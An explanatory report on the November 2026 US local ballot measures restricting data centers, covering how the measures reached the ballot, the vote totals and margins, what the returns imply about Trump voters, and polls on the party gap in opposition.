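# The bipartisan vote against data centers in the United States, November 2026

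## Data centers, local ballot measures and what "bipartisan" can mean

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for others, along with the power and cooling they need. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted fewer or more tightly controlled data centers (the limit side) won 40 of them. The same election went heavily to the Democrats. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reported that they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by November 5. Yet outlets and campaign groups on both the right and the left welcomed the data center results, and many people described the vote as bipartisan. Whether it was depends partly on the evidence and partly on what the word means. It also matters which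 grievance (electricity, water, jobs, local control) brought people to the same side.

### What a data center draws, and why there are more of them

Opening a website or checking email sends a request over fiber-optic cable to a server in a data center. The United States has more than 5,400 data centers, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a Rockefeller Institute of Government policy brief (Scott, 2026). One that a company runs for its own data typically has 2,000 to 5,000 servers and draws 5 to 10 megawatts (MW, or million watts). A hyperscale data center, a very large one built for cloud computing or AI, has at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet of floor space, and Scott puts its rating at 100 MW. Running at that rate all year, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 81,000 homes. Some projects are larger still, such as a 500 MW campus in Meridian, Mississippi.

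AI accounts for much of the recent growth. Training a large model takes great numbers of graphics processors, specialized chips that do AI calculations, and the finished model needs more of them to answer millions of users. The chips run hot, so the buildings also need heavy cooling, increasingly with liquid piped straight to the processors. Scott wrote in May 2026 that demand had risen most sharply in the preceding two years. Industry forecasters expect the average American data center to grow from 40 MW in 2025 to 60 MW by 2028. In Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, nearly 400 data centers were operating, 124 were under construction and companies had announced another 509. Some announced projects never open, but residents usually start to organize at the announcement or the first zoning hearing, long before construction begins.

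### Who decides on a project

More than one office decides whether a data center gets built. The developer needs land with the right zoning, and zoning is usually up to a city or village council, a township board or a county government. Frederick County, Maryland, for example, rezoned 838 acres near Adamstown for data centers. Local governments also control money and public land. In Clarksville, Arkansas, the city council passed two ordinances authorizing a total of up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds for a single data center development.

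States set the terms on which local governments act. A legislature can grant tax exemptions, pause construction statewide, or override local rules (preemption). Maine's lawmakers passed a moratorium that would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, conceded that a moratorium would be "appropriate" but vetoed this one because it would have stopped a project with strong local support on the site of a closed paper mill. South Dakota's lawmakers considered a statewide halt but instead passed a law that bars the state from limiting a local government's authority to regulate or ban data centers. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, sees both cases as part of a general pattern in which blocking development costs a state more in tax revenue and investment than it costs a town.

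Yet another body, usually a state utility commission, sets electricity rates. It decides what a utility may charge its largest customers and how it may spread the cost of new lines and power plants over everyone else. Voters in a town can refuse a data center land or tax money, but they cannot set its electricity rate, and a data center in the next county may draw on the same grid. A local ban therefore addresses complaints about bills indirectly at best. A citizen petition filed in Massachusetts in 2026 would combine local approval with protection from higher bills. According to Ballotpedia News' *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval*, no local office could issue a permit until the developer had a contract shielding other customers from the data center's costs, a certificate that the water system could supply it, a drought plan, and the approval of two-thirds of the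 local electorate. The proposal could go to a statewide vote in November 2028 at the earliest.

### How a question reaches a local ballot

In a ballot measure, voters decide a policy question instead of choosing between candidates. A measure can reach the ballot in several ways, and the data center measures of 2026 included examples of each.

In an initiative, citizens write a proposal and collect signatures to force a vote on it. Residents of Janesville, Wisconsin, used one to require voter approval before a former General Motors site could go to any development costing more than $450 million. A referendum also starts with signatures, but voters decide whether to keep or strike down something a government has already done. MultiState calls it "essentially a veto by the people". Augusta Township, Michigan, held one on an ordinance that rezoned land for a data center. A governing body can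 also refer a question to voters, which is how a proposed ban reached the ballot in Monterey Park, California. Some measures are only advisory. Wrightstown, Wisconsin, voted on one in August, and the village administrator said the aim was to show how residents felt about data centers (Charniak, 2026, *Wrightstown residents to vote on data center referendum Tuesday*).

The raw yes and no totals are misleading because a yes vote means different things on different measures. A yes vote on an initiative to ban data centers limits them, while a yes vote in a referendum on a rezoning usually allows the project to continue. Of the 41 November measures, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy 2026), a survey by the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, counts 28 in which a yes vote restricted or conditioned development and 13 in which it allowed or supported it. Anyone adding up the results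 has to recode them first. Redbud Consulting's election-night tracker, also titled *Data Centers on the Ballot*, assigned every answer to "Restrict" or "Allow", whatever the wording of the question.

Residents often had to fight to get a petition onto the ballot. In Trenton, Ohio, five residents submitted 336 valid signatures for a charter amendment banning data centers. The city council refused to send it to the voters, arguing that the petition needed signatures from 10% of the city's 8,197 registered voters, or 820 people. The Ohio Supreme Court held that the state constitution requires 10% of the votes cast at the last municipal election, in which 1,277 people voted, so 128 signatures were enough, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The village of Ashville, south of Columbus, had made a deal with the company EdgeConneX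 for two data centers and a gas plant on village land. It argued that residents could not challenge the deal by referendum because it was emergency legislation. The same court unanimously ordered the village to hand the petitions to election officials, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rules on potential vote on two data centers* (2026).

Other petitions never went to a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists early failures, including two in Missouri. In Independence, a judge ruled that the city's tax incentives for a data center were not open to a referendum. In Joplin, opponents collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data center ordinance they thought too weak, and the council repealed it before anyone could vote.

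Montminy reports that 31 of the 38 measures certified by September came from citizen petitions, and governing bodies referred the other seven. Most of the places that voted in November therefore already had someone who objected strongly enough to go door to door, and as in Trenton, a few people can be enough for a petition. A near-sweep in such towns is good evidence about how they feel, but weaker evidence about the thousands of towns that held no vote.

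### From Port Washington to November

The series began in Port Washington, a small city north of Milwaukee where a large data center backed by President Trump was already under construction. On April 7, 2026, voters there approved an initiative by 2,710 votes to 1,371. It requires the city to get voter approval before creating any large tax incremental district, which uses the extra property tax from a new development to pay for related public costs. The threshold is $10 million in either base value or project costs. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, reported the vote as the first of its kind. The new rule does not affect the data center that prompted it because it covers only future districts, according to TMJ4's *Port Washington voters handily pass referendum giving them a voice*. A regional chamber of commerce still sued to block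 the ordinance. In October a judge upheld it, according to Miston (2026), in *Port Washington data center, judge upholds voter approval ordinance*.

Five other places held votes before November: Monterey Park, Augusta Township, Wrightstown, and the New Hampshire towns of Canterbury and Nottingham. Counting Port Washington, the side favoring limits on data centers won all six votes. The sample is small, but it includes both a Los Angeles suburb and a Wisconsin village.

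Meanwhile in Ohio, a volunteer group called Conserve Ohio, led by residents of rural Brown and Adams counties, proposed amending the state constitution to ban new data centers that draw more than 25 MW. Scott calculates that this is about as much power as 20,000 homes use year-round, and a quarter of what a typical hyperscale center uses. Henry notes in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the limit is low enough to rule out most modern data centers.

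On March 26 Ohio's Republican attorney general, Dave Yost, certified in a letter that the petition's title and summary were "fair and truthful", which implied no view of the proposal's merits (Ohio Attorney General, *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center*, 2026). A week later the Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously to treat the proposal as a single amendment. The sponsors then needed more than 413,000 signatures, from at least 44 of the state's 88 counties, by July 1. They would have needed at least twice as many if the board had split the proposal. "We've never done nothing like this before," the organizer Nikki Gerber told reporters (WYSU, *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle*, 2026).

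In June, Conserve Ohio's database showed 76,626 signatures, about 18% of its goal, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). The campaign then turned to the November 2027 ballot. The signatures it had collected remain valid because it never submitted them. Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*. That election is now the one held in 2026 instead of 2022, and because turnout in November set a record, the campaign will need more signatures than before, as Kasler (2026) reported in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*. A local campaign in Columbus needs just over 12,000 signatures for a charter amendment banning large data centers, which the city cleared for signature collection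 in mid-November, according to Shillcock (2026) in *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027*.

No state held a statewide vote on data centers in 2026. Such a vote would have helped because it would have included towns with no data center fight as well as towns that had one.

### Three claims in one word

Local measures carry no party label, and because the ballot is secret, no official record shows how any Republican or Democrat voted on them. Wisconsin does not register voters by party. People who call the vote bipartisan are therefore making an inference, and they may mean any of three things.

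People who call the vote bipartisan may mean that Republican and Democratic voters agree. Surveys are the natural way to test this, since a pollster can ask the same person about party and about data centers. The key figure is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer. A majority in each party with a small gap between them would support the claim well, while majorities thirty points apart would support only a weaker version. But most surveys ask about data centers in general, and someone who dislikes the idea of one nearby may not have voted to ban it. Voters in the two parties could also agree on the vote for different reasons.

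Election returns can also be used to calculate the minimum share of Republicans who supported limits. If Republicans make up a share *r* of those who voted on a measure, and the limit side won a share *L*, then at least (*L* − (1 − *r*)) / *r* of the Republicans supported limits. This minimum assumes that every other voter supported them too. In a town where 60% of voters are Republicans, a 70% win for the limit side means that at least half of the Republicans voted for limits, while a 55% win means that at least a quarter did. If half of Port Washington's voters had been Republicans, its 66% yes vote would mean that at least about a third of them voted yes. The true share could be much higher, but it can't be determined from the returns alone.

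"Bipartisan" can also mean that Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning places vote alike. Election returns are the right evidence for this claim, because they let us compare each town's result on the measure with its vote for president or governor. But similar results across towns don't show that voters in both parties agree. As the 55% example shows, a Republican town can pass a ban that three-quarters of its Republicans oppose. The comparison also has the same problem as the petitions, because most towns without an organized opposition never voted on a measure.

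"Bipartisan" can also describe politicians and the press. The evidence for that comes from roll calls, vetoes, campaign statements and articles, which can differ from what voters think. Trump backed the Port Washington project. Mills vetoed a moratorium that her state's legislature had passed, while another Democratic governor, Maura Healey of Massachusetts, suspended tax breaks for data centers two months after the Port Washington vote. Approving coverage is easy to find on the left. *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (Tandanpolie, 2026), a Salon report on the Ohio petition drive, is one example. Calling the coverage bipartisan would require a similar article from the right, and even the two together would not be evidence of how their readers voted.

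Writers easily switch between these meanings. The summary of Keeping's (2026) guest column on the Wrightstown vote, *Big Tech wants Wisconsin land for data centers*, describes Wisconsin politicians who "scramble to catch up with bipartisan backlash". Here, "bipartisan" refers to agreement among voters. Voters may well agree across party lines, but the Wrightstown vote could not establish this because the ballots did not record party affiliation.

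## Election returns: how the 41 measures came out, and where

The 41 measures ranged from outright bans to opinion questions with no legal force. Voters sided with limits on data centers on 40 of them, approving 27 and rejecting 13. The table uses Bonatesta's breakdown.

| Measure | Result | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Partial ban (mostly on large data centers) | Approved | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
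| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning for unincorporated land | Approved | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Advisory question against data centers | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
| Voter approval of large developments | Approved | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantee from developers | Approved | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Advisory question in favor of data centers | Defeated | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
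| Rezoning for a data center | Defeated | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Data centers as a permitted use of one area | Defeated | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms of a deal with a developer | Defeated | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Review rule for industrial projects (the limit side's one loss) | Defeated | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Of the 41 measures, Ohio had 21, Illinois seven, Maine four, Kansas three, and six other states one each. About four in five were in the Midwest. Nine measures were advisory, including all seven in Illinois. The limit side won 31 of the 32 binding measures.

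At most 38 places voted on the 41 measures, because Wilmington, Ohio, voted on four parcels of land at once. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that Ohio's 21 measures were spread across 18 communities.

The 40 wins also differ in how much they restrict data centers. Trenton capped new data centers at 25 MW. Grove City now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Perry still allows hyperscale data centers, but a developer who wants certain tax breaks must first post a bond to back its promises of local revenue.

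Sprigg Township, in Adams County, adopted zoning. Without it, the township would have had no control over a data center proposed for the site of a former power plant. On November 30, residents asked the township's trustees to use their new zoning authority to impose a moratorium. The trustees declined after heated comment, according to DeLancey (2026) in *Adams County data center moratorium hits trustee roadblock during raucus meeting*.

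### Why the totals differ

Other reports of the election give 45 or 47 measures. Redbud Consulting's tracker listed 45 just after the polls closed. At that point, supporters of limits had won 33, led in six and lost one, and five had no results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. By November 8, Alex Lundry, who built the tracker, had counted 47 measures and 46 wins for limits. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 21 measures in Ohio, as Ballotpedia does, so the difference lies in other states.

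Lundry counts seven moratoriums or pauses in Maine, while Ballotpedia counts three. Lundry also counts one more ban and one more advisory question. Maine's votes are easy to miss because its secretary of state does not report local questions. Redbud had to get the counts for its tracker from each town.

Ballotpedia also reports a total of 47, but for a different set of measures. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) adds the six votes held before November to the 41. The side favoring limits won 46 of these 47 as well, so "46 of 47" can refer to either set. A social media thread that Tom's Hardware quoted on election night gave the number of states as 13 instead of ten because it included recalls of politicians who had supported data centers.

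Sources disagree about the Ohio bans too. Ballotpedia lists three full and eight partial bans there. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five outright bans (Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua) and four bans on data centers above 25 MW (Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury). Adding Trenton makes ten, matching the headline of The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026). The sources may differ partly because Ballotpedia counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. In all these counts, the side favoring limits lost only in Harwood.

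### How wide the margins were

Few of the votes were close. The limit side's median share across Lundry's 47 measures was about 77%. Its share of all the votes combined, roughly 260,000, was 73%, which is lower because large places count for more in the total. Some large places still voted heavily for limits. Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, was at 83% with ballots still to count.

Support for the limit side varied with the kind of question. It averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers, 79% in votes on a specific project, 78% for bans on data centers of any size, 74% for moratoriums, and 71% for bans above a size threshold. Rules about procedure that did not mention data centers, such as township zoning or a public vote on big developments, averaged 51%. Grove City's rule passed with 55%, and Sprigg Township's zoning passed with 53% of 627 ballots, the narrowest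 result of the night.

Lundry concludes that people reject a data center they can picture but hesitate when a measure concerns a procedure. The side favoring limits averaged 76% where the ballot named data centers and 64% in the nine measures where it did not. Excluding Harwood, one of those nine, raises the second average to about 69% and narrows the gap from twelve points to seven.

No one assigned the ballot wording to towns at random. A resident of Sprigg Township could oppose the data center and still vote against zoning, because zoning restricts every landowner. The low yes share there may therefore understate opposition to the data center.

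### What the returns prove about Trump voters

The calculation above for Republicans also works for people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, using his share of the presidential vote instead of the Republican share of voters. If Trump won 75% in a town and the limit side won 70%, at least 60% of his voters there backed limits.

The calculation assumes that Trump voters made up the same share of the electorate in both elections. That is unlikely to be exactly true, because some people who vote for president skip midterms, others move, and some leave local questions blank.

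The table applies the bound to ten places. The shares for Trenton and Piqua come from Knobel (2026), *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, and The Highland County Press, which gives Piqua's margin as two to one. Harwood's share is 105 of 430 votes, and the other shares come from Lundry. Trump's shares are for the whole county, rounded to about five points, and a town's share can differ from its county's. The last column applies the same reasoning to everyone who did not vote for Trump.

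| Place | Limit side's share | Trump 2024, county (approx.) | Minimum share of Trump voters for limits | Minimum share of other voters for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | 88% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Perry, Ohio | 87% | 55% | 76% | 71% |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 80% | 75% | 73% | 20% |
| Ashville, Ohio | 80% | 75% | 73% | 20% |
| Trenton, Ohio | 80% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Piqua, Ohio | 67% | 70% | 53% | 0% |
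| Alhambra, California | 83% | 30% | 43% | 76% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | 53% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Grove City, Ohio | 55% | 35% | 0% | 31% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | 24% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the first six places, at least half of Trump's voters must have backed limits if the county figures are about right. In Wilmington, the minimum share of Trump voters who backed limits would fall only from 73% to 69% if they made up 65% of the people who voted there in November instead of 75%. Alhambra's minimum is much less stable because Trump voters are a small group there, so moving Trump's share up or down by five points moves the minimum by about ten.

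A zero in the table means only that the returns prove nothing about that group. The county figure is probably a poor guide to Grove City, because the county includes Columbus, which is much more Democratic than most of its suburbs. Even if Grove City had split evenly in 2024, a 55% vote would prove only that at least one in ten Trump voters supported the measure.

The last column matters because a vote is bipartisan only if both sides took part. Wilmington's 80% proves that most Trump voters there wanted limits, but the town has so few Democrats that the result proves almost nothing about them. The returns can't rule out that they favored the data center, though few people would guess that they did.

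Morgan County and Perry are the strongest cases of bipartisan support for limits. Only 12% of Morgan County's voters opposed them. If Trump's share there was between 24% and 76%, that 12% is less than half of his voters and less than half of everyone else. The same is true of Perry if his share was between 26% and 74%. A rough estimate of the presidential vote is therefore enough to show that majorities on both sides supported limits in both places. Morgan County's advisory vote was countywide, so the county's presidential figure covers the same area.

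Few places meet that standard. At the median share of 77%, majorities of both groups are mathematically necessary only where Trump won between 46% and 54% of the vote.

In Ottawa, Kansas, voters passed a ten-year ban on hyperscale data centers after a months-long campaign by the group Ottawa United. The broadcaster KSHB, quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Ottawa, Kansas Against Data Center* (2026), called the result a landslide. Trump won about 70% of the vote in the surrounding county, so if more than 65% of voters backed the ban, at least half of his voters supported it. Ballotpedia lists two other partial bans in Kansas, both of which passed.

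Precinct returns could raise these minimums. For example, a town might have two precincts with 100 voters each. In the first, 90 voted for Trump and 90 for limits, so at least 80 Trump voters must have backed limits. In the second, 30 voted for Trump and 50 for limits, so possibly none of the Trump voters backed limits. The minimum for the town is therefore 80 of 120 Trump voters, or two-thirds. Calculated from the townwide totals alone, 60% for Trump and 70% for limits, the minimum would be half.

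### Harwood, North Dakota

Voters in Harwood, which has about 940 residents and is ten miles from Fargo, rejected the limit side's proposal by 325 votes to 105. The ballot question was narrower than whether to support data centers, though headlines described the result as a vote for them.

The proposal would have amended the city's charter to require an independent professional review of the technical information, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a large industrial project. According to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, the rule would have covered other large industrial projects as well as data centers. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, was already building in Harwood.

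Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment and objected to reading the result as a referendum on data centers. He argued that the amendment could affect other businesses and that its requirements would have been a financial burden on such a small city.

The amendment grew out of a fight over a data center. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer'*, reports that Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood. By January they had drafted the amendment, choosing a charter change because they saw it as stronger than an ordinance. Swartz was worried about noise, among other things, with an elementary school about a mile from the site. The site covers 160 acres and could grow to 900.

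Greenwood suggests that the project's progress and the rule's wider reach may explain the result. Port Washington is a reason to doubt that these are enough to explain it. A data center was also under construction there, and the initiative also did not affect that project and applied to other kinds of development, but it passed with 66% of the vote.

Port Washington's rule gave residents a veto over tax districts, while Harwood's would have added steps for a small city government to carry out. The mayor's argument about cost may have persuaded people who didn't like data centers, or most people in Harwood may have been content with the project. The vote doesn't show which explanation is right, and 430 ballots add little to the national picture.

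### Clarksville, Arkansas, and the December votes

Opponents of data centers lost more clearly on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld the bonds for a data center that Serverfarm was already building there (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

Voters decided on two ordinances. The larger authorized up to $50 billion in bonds for equipment and improvements, and the smaller up to $5 billion for buying land. Both also authorized an agreement for the company to make payments in place of taxes. Together, the bond limits are about eight times the project's reported cost. Opponents had gathered 425 signatures to force a vote on each ordinance.

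McCauley notes that voters were not asked whether the data center should be built. Construction had begun earlier in the year, and opposition appeared only after developers started clearing trees, according to *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026). A voter who disliked the project could have doubted that rejecting the bonds would stop it.

Wilmington's voters overturned all four rezonings with about 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The project they rejected was probably already dead, while Clarksville's voters were deciding how to finance one that was under construction.

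With Clarksville's two measures added to Ballotpedia's total for the year, the side favoring limits won 46 of 49. Its losses came in two towns, both in states that Trump carried easily. Most of its wins also came in Republican-leaning areas, so two towns are too few to suggest a partisan pattern.

Two more votes are due in December. On December 8, Hollis, Maine, will vote on a 180-day moratorium on new or expanded data centers. It would apply to those with at least 2,500 square feet of data center area, counting access roads and parking lots. The town's select board lowered the threshold from 25,000 square feet on November 4, the day after the election.

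On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on banning data centers whose combined demand is 25 MW or more. This should be the more informative of the two votes. Mandan is in the same state as Harwood, but its ballot names data centers, and Stark Power has not begun construction on the project that prompted the vote. If the ban passes easily, it will look more likely that Harwood's voters were rejecting the procedure.

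### Which places got to vote

Most of these measures came from citizen petitions. In Trenton, the Woodsdale and Trenton Environmental Resistance collected the signatures (Costello and Nissley, 2026, *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*). Urbana's residents pressed for a moratorium at a city meeting before they voted for a ban (Martinez-Smiley, 2026, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*). In Upper Sandusky, a company proposed a gas plant in June to power a data center on adjacent land, and by November the city had voted for a ban.

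A petition is better evidence of how a vote will go when it requires more signatures. Wilmington's referendum required 1,122, equal to 35% of the voters in the last election for governor. The campaign filed 1,529 in March, according to Ballotpedia, which is nearly half of that turnout, so the 80% vote is not very surprising. Clarksville's 425 signatures were enough to force a vote but were weaker evidence of how it would go.

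Some places with strong opposition never voted in November. In Frederick County, Maryland, opponents of a rezoning had 21,029 valid signatures by April and needed only 15,611, but Maryland is not among the ten states in Ballotpedia's count. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected a petition with about 2,800 signatures because it lacked legal descriptions of the properties. The Ohio Supreme Court blocked a measure to restrict data centers in Wilmington (Shakur, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure*).

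State law also affects the selection. Kansans relied on a state statute that lets residents petition for local ordinances. O'Shea Becker (2026) reported in *Can Kansas voters block data centers?* that they were still testing in August whether the statute covered data center bans.

Data centers would probably not have done better if the blocked petitions had gone to a vote, since the sponsors of those petitions had organized too. Data centers might have done better in towns where nobody started a petition, since some of those towns may want one and many have never had to think about it.

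Lundry cites a national CBS News exit poll in which 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. In the table, the minimum share of Trump voters who backed limits exceeds 62% in Wilmington, Ashville, Trenton, Perry and Morgan County. The questions differ, and not every Trump voter is a Republican, but the gap suggests that Trump's supporters in these places were more opposed to data centers than Republicans elsewhere. A nearby project or a local campaign could explain the difference.

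The gap may be smaller in Ohio. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The poll was not confined to towns with a measure on the ballot, yet its result is close to the pooled share for limits in the local votes.

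## Opinion surveys: how far Democrats and Republicans agree

Polls in 2026 that asked Americans to take a side on a data center near their homes usually found most Republicans opposed and an even larger majority of Democrats opposed. The party gap ranged from 12 points in March to 25 on election day, so journalists could correctly describe the same public as united or divided. In July, Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that views had grown more polarized over six months. In September, PBS News based *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) on a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

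### Gallup's 12-point gap

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone on March 2–18. It asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI technology in the United States. Overall, 71% were opposed and 27% were in favor. Among Democrats, 75% were somewhat or strongly opposed, as were 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans.

Gallup's margin of error of plus or minus 4 points applies to the whole sample. Each party group is much smaller, so its margin is wider. Gallup's topline does not list the group sizes, but the party results average out to the national ones if the sample included very roughly 280 Democrats and 280 Republicans.

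In a simple random sample, the 95% margin for a share *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives 5.7 points for the Republicans' 63% and 5.1 for the Democrats' 75%. Gallup also weights its data to match the population, which adds error. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of 3.1 points, but Gallup reports 4, so the party margins should also be about 1.3 times as large, or 7.3 and 6.6 points. Clear majorities of both parties were therefore opposed, probably 56% to 70% of Republicans and 68% to 82% of Democrats.

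Combining the two margins (the square root of 7.3² + 6.6²) gives a margin of about 10 points for the gap. The 12-point gap is therefore probably a real difference, but it could be as small as 2 points or as large as 22.

The parties differed more in how strongly they felt. In Gallup's article on the survey, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. The Washington Times (2026) presented those figures as the shares with a "not in my backyard" attitude, which makes it look as though most Republicans had no objection.

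In the same interviews, Gallup asked about building a nuclear power plant in the respondent's area, which 57% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans opposed. This 14-point gap was about the same as the gap on data centers, but majorities of both parties opposed data centers.

### How the gap grew

Later surveys asked similar questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed in early summer, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) covers an April survey of voters. In the exit poll in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), 76% of respondents opposed a data center in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted mainly for Republican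 candidates.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Republicans opposed | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 75% | 74% | 63% | 12 |
| Change Research | April | Voters | 73–76% | – | 53–55% | About 20 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 69% | 53% | 54% | 15 |
| CBS News exit poll | November 3 | Midterm voters | 87% | 78% | 62% | 25 |

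The Republican figures range from 53% to 63%, and the Democratic figures from 69% to 87%. The pollsters use different methods, so comparing the rows is not a reliable way to measure change over time.

Other surveys also found more opposition than support in both parties. A mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters by Embold Research for Heatmap Pro found 75% opposed, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 among Republicans. That 32-point difference corresponds to a party gap of only about 16 points, because the margin changes by two points for each percentage point of voters who move from support to opposition. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, a survey of 3,200 Americans, found majorities opposed across party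 lines.

Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,045 likely voters on November 15–17, after the election, and found that 57% would oppose the construction of a data center in their community, while 35% would support it (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*). Opposition had risen from 52% in July. The results by party are available only to Rasmussen subscribers.

The best evidence of a widening gap comes from Wisconsin, where Marquette Law School has asked registered voters nearly the same question five times. Interviewers mention that companies are proposing or building several large data centers in the state, and ask whether the benefits outweigh the costs or the costs outweigh the benefits. The table gives the shares who said the costs were greater, from Marquette Law School's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026).

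| Dates | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | 55% | 56% | 55% | 53% | 3 |
| February 11–19, 2026 | 70% | 85% | 76% | 55% | 30 |
| March 11–18, 2026 | 69% | 77% | 69% | 62% | 15 |
| July 8–16, 2026 | 76% | 88% | 71% | 67% | 21 |
| August 12–20, 2026 | 78% | 94% | 80% | 64% | 30 |

In Marquette's October 2025 survey, 55% of Wisconsin voters said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits, and party made little difference. By the time a later survey put the total at about 70%, the gap between the parties was 30 points. People sometimes mistakenly combine the 70% figure with the earlier finding that party made little difference.

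Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, noted that October that the parties did not differ. He linked this to the issue being new and candidates not yet having campaigned on it, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). Candidates have since campaigned on it, but Republicans did not become more favorable to data centers. The share of Republicans who said the costs outweigh the benefits rose by 11 points over the ten months, while the share of Democrats who said so rose by 38.

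In Marquette's national survey of April 8–16, 69% of 982 respondents said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, up from 62% in January (The Center Square, *Poll*). Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans held this view, according to Wisconsin Public Radio (2026).

Some organizers expect that most Republicans will eventually stop opposing data centers. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Grist (2026) that the dispute reminded him of the early fight over hydraulic fracturing for gas, which many Republicans opposed before the question "slowly became a partisan issue". In surveys through November, the gap between the parties widened, but a majority of Republicans still opposed data centers.

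### Which Republicans object

Grist reports that conservative Republicans were more likely than moderate ones to oppose a data center in their area, by 53% to 44%. Anthony Leiserowitz, director of the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, told Grist he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart in which conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than other Republicans were.

The nine-point difference may be due to chance, because moderate Republicans are a small group in any national survey. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher et al., 2026) surveyed 930 registered voters in April. A sample of that size might include 250 conservative Republicans and 110 moderate ones, which would give the difference between them a margin of error of about 11 points, even before allowing for weighting.

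A memo from the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), based on polling by Global Strategy Group, similarly lists "less conservative Republicans" among the people who support data centers whatever their power source.

But the January POLITICO Poll found Trump's most committed supporters the most favorable to data centers. Of Trump voters who called themselves MAGA Republicans, 55% supported a new data center in their area, compared with 38% of his other voters and 36% of Kamala Harris's, according to a POLITICO article reposted as Viral Trends Report's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026). The results need not conflict, because conservatives and self-described MAGA Republicans overlap only partly, and a conservative who is not especially loyal to Trump has less reason to adopt his enthusiasm for data centers. Opinion also changed considerably between January and the spring.

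### How the wording moves the answer

Voters are more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally. Opposition rose to 52% for data centers in New Jersey and 65% for data centers in their own town.

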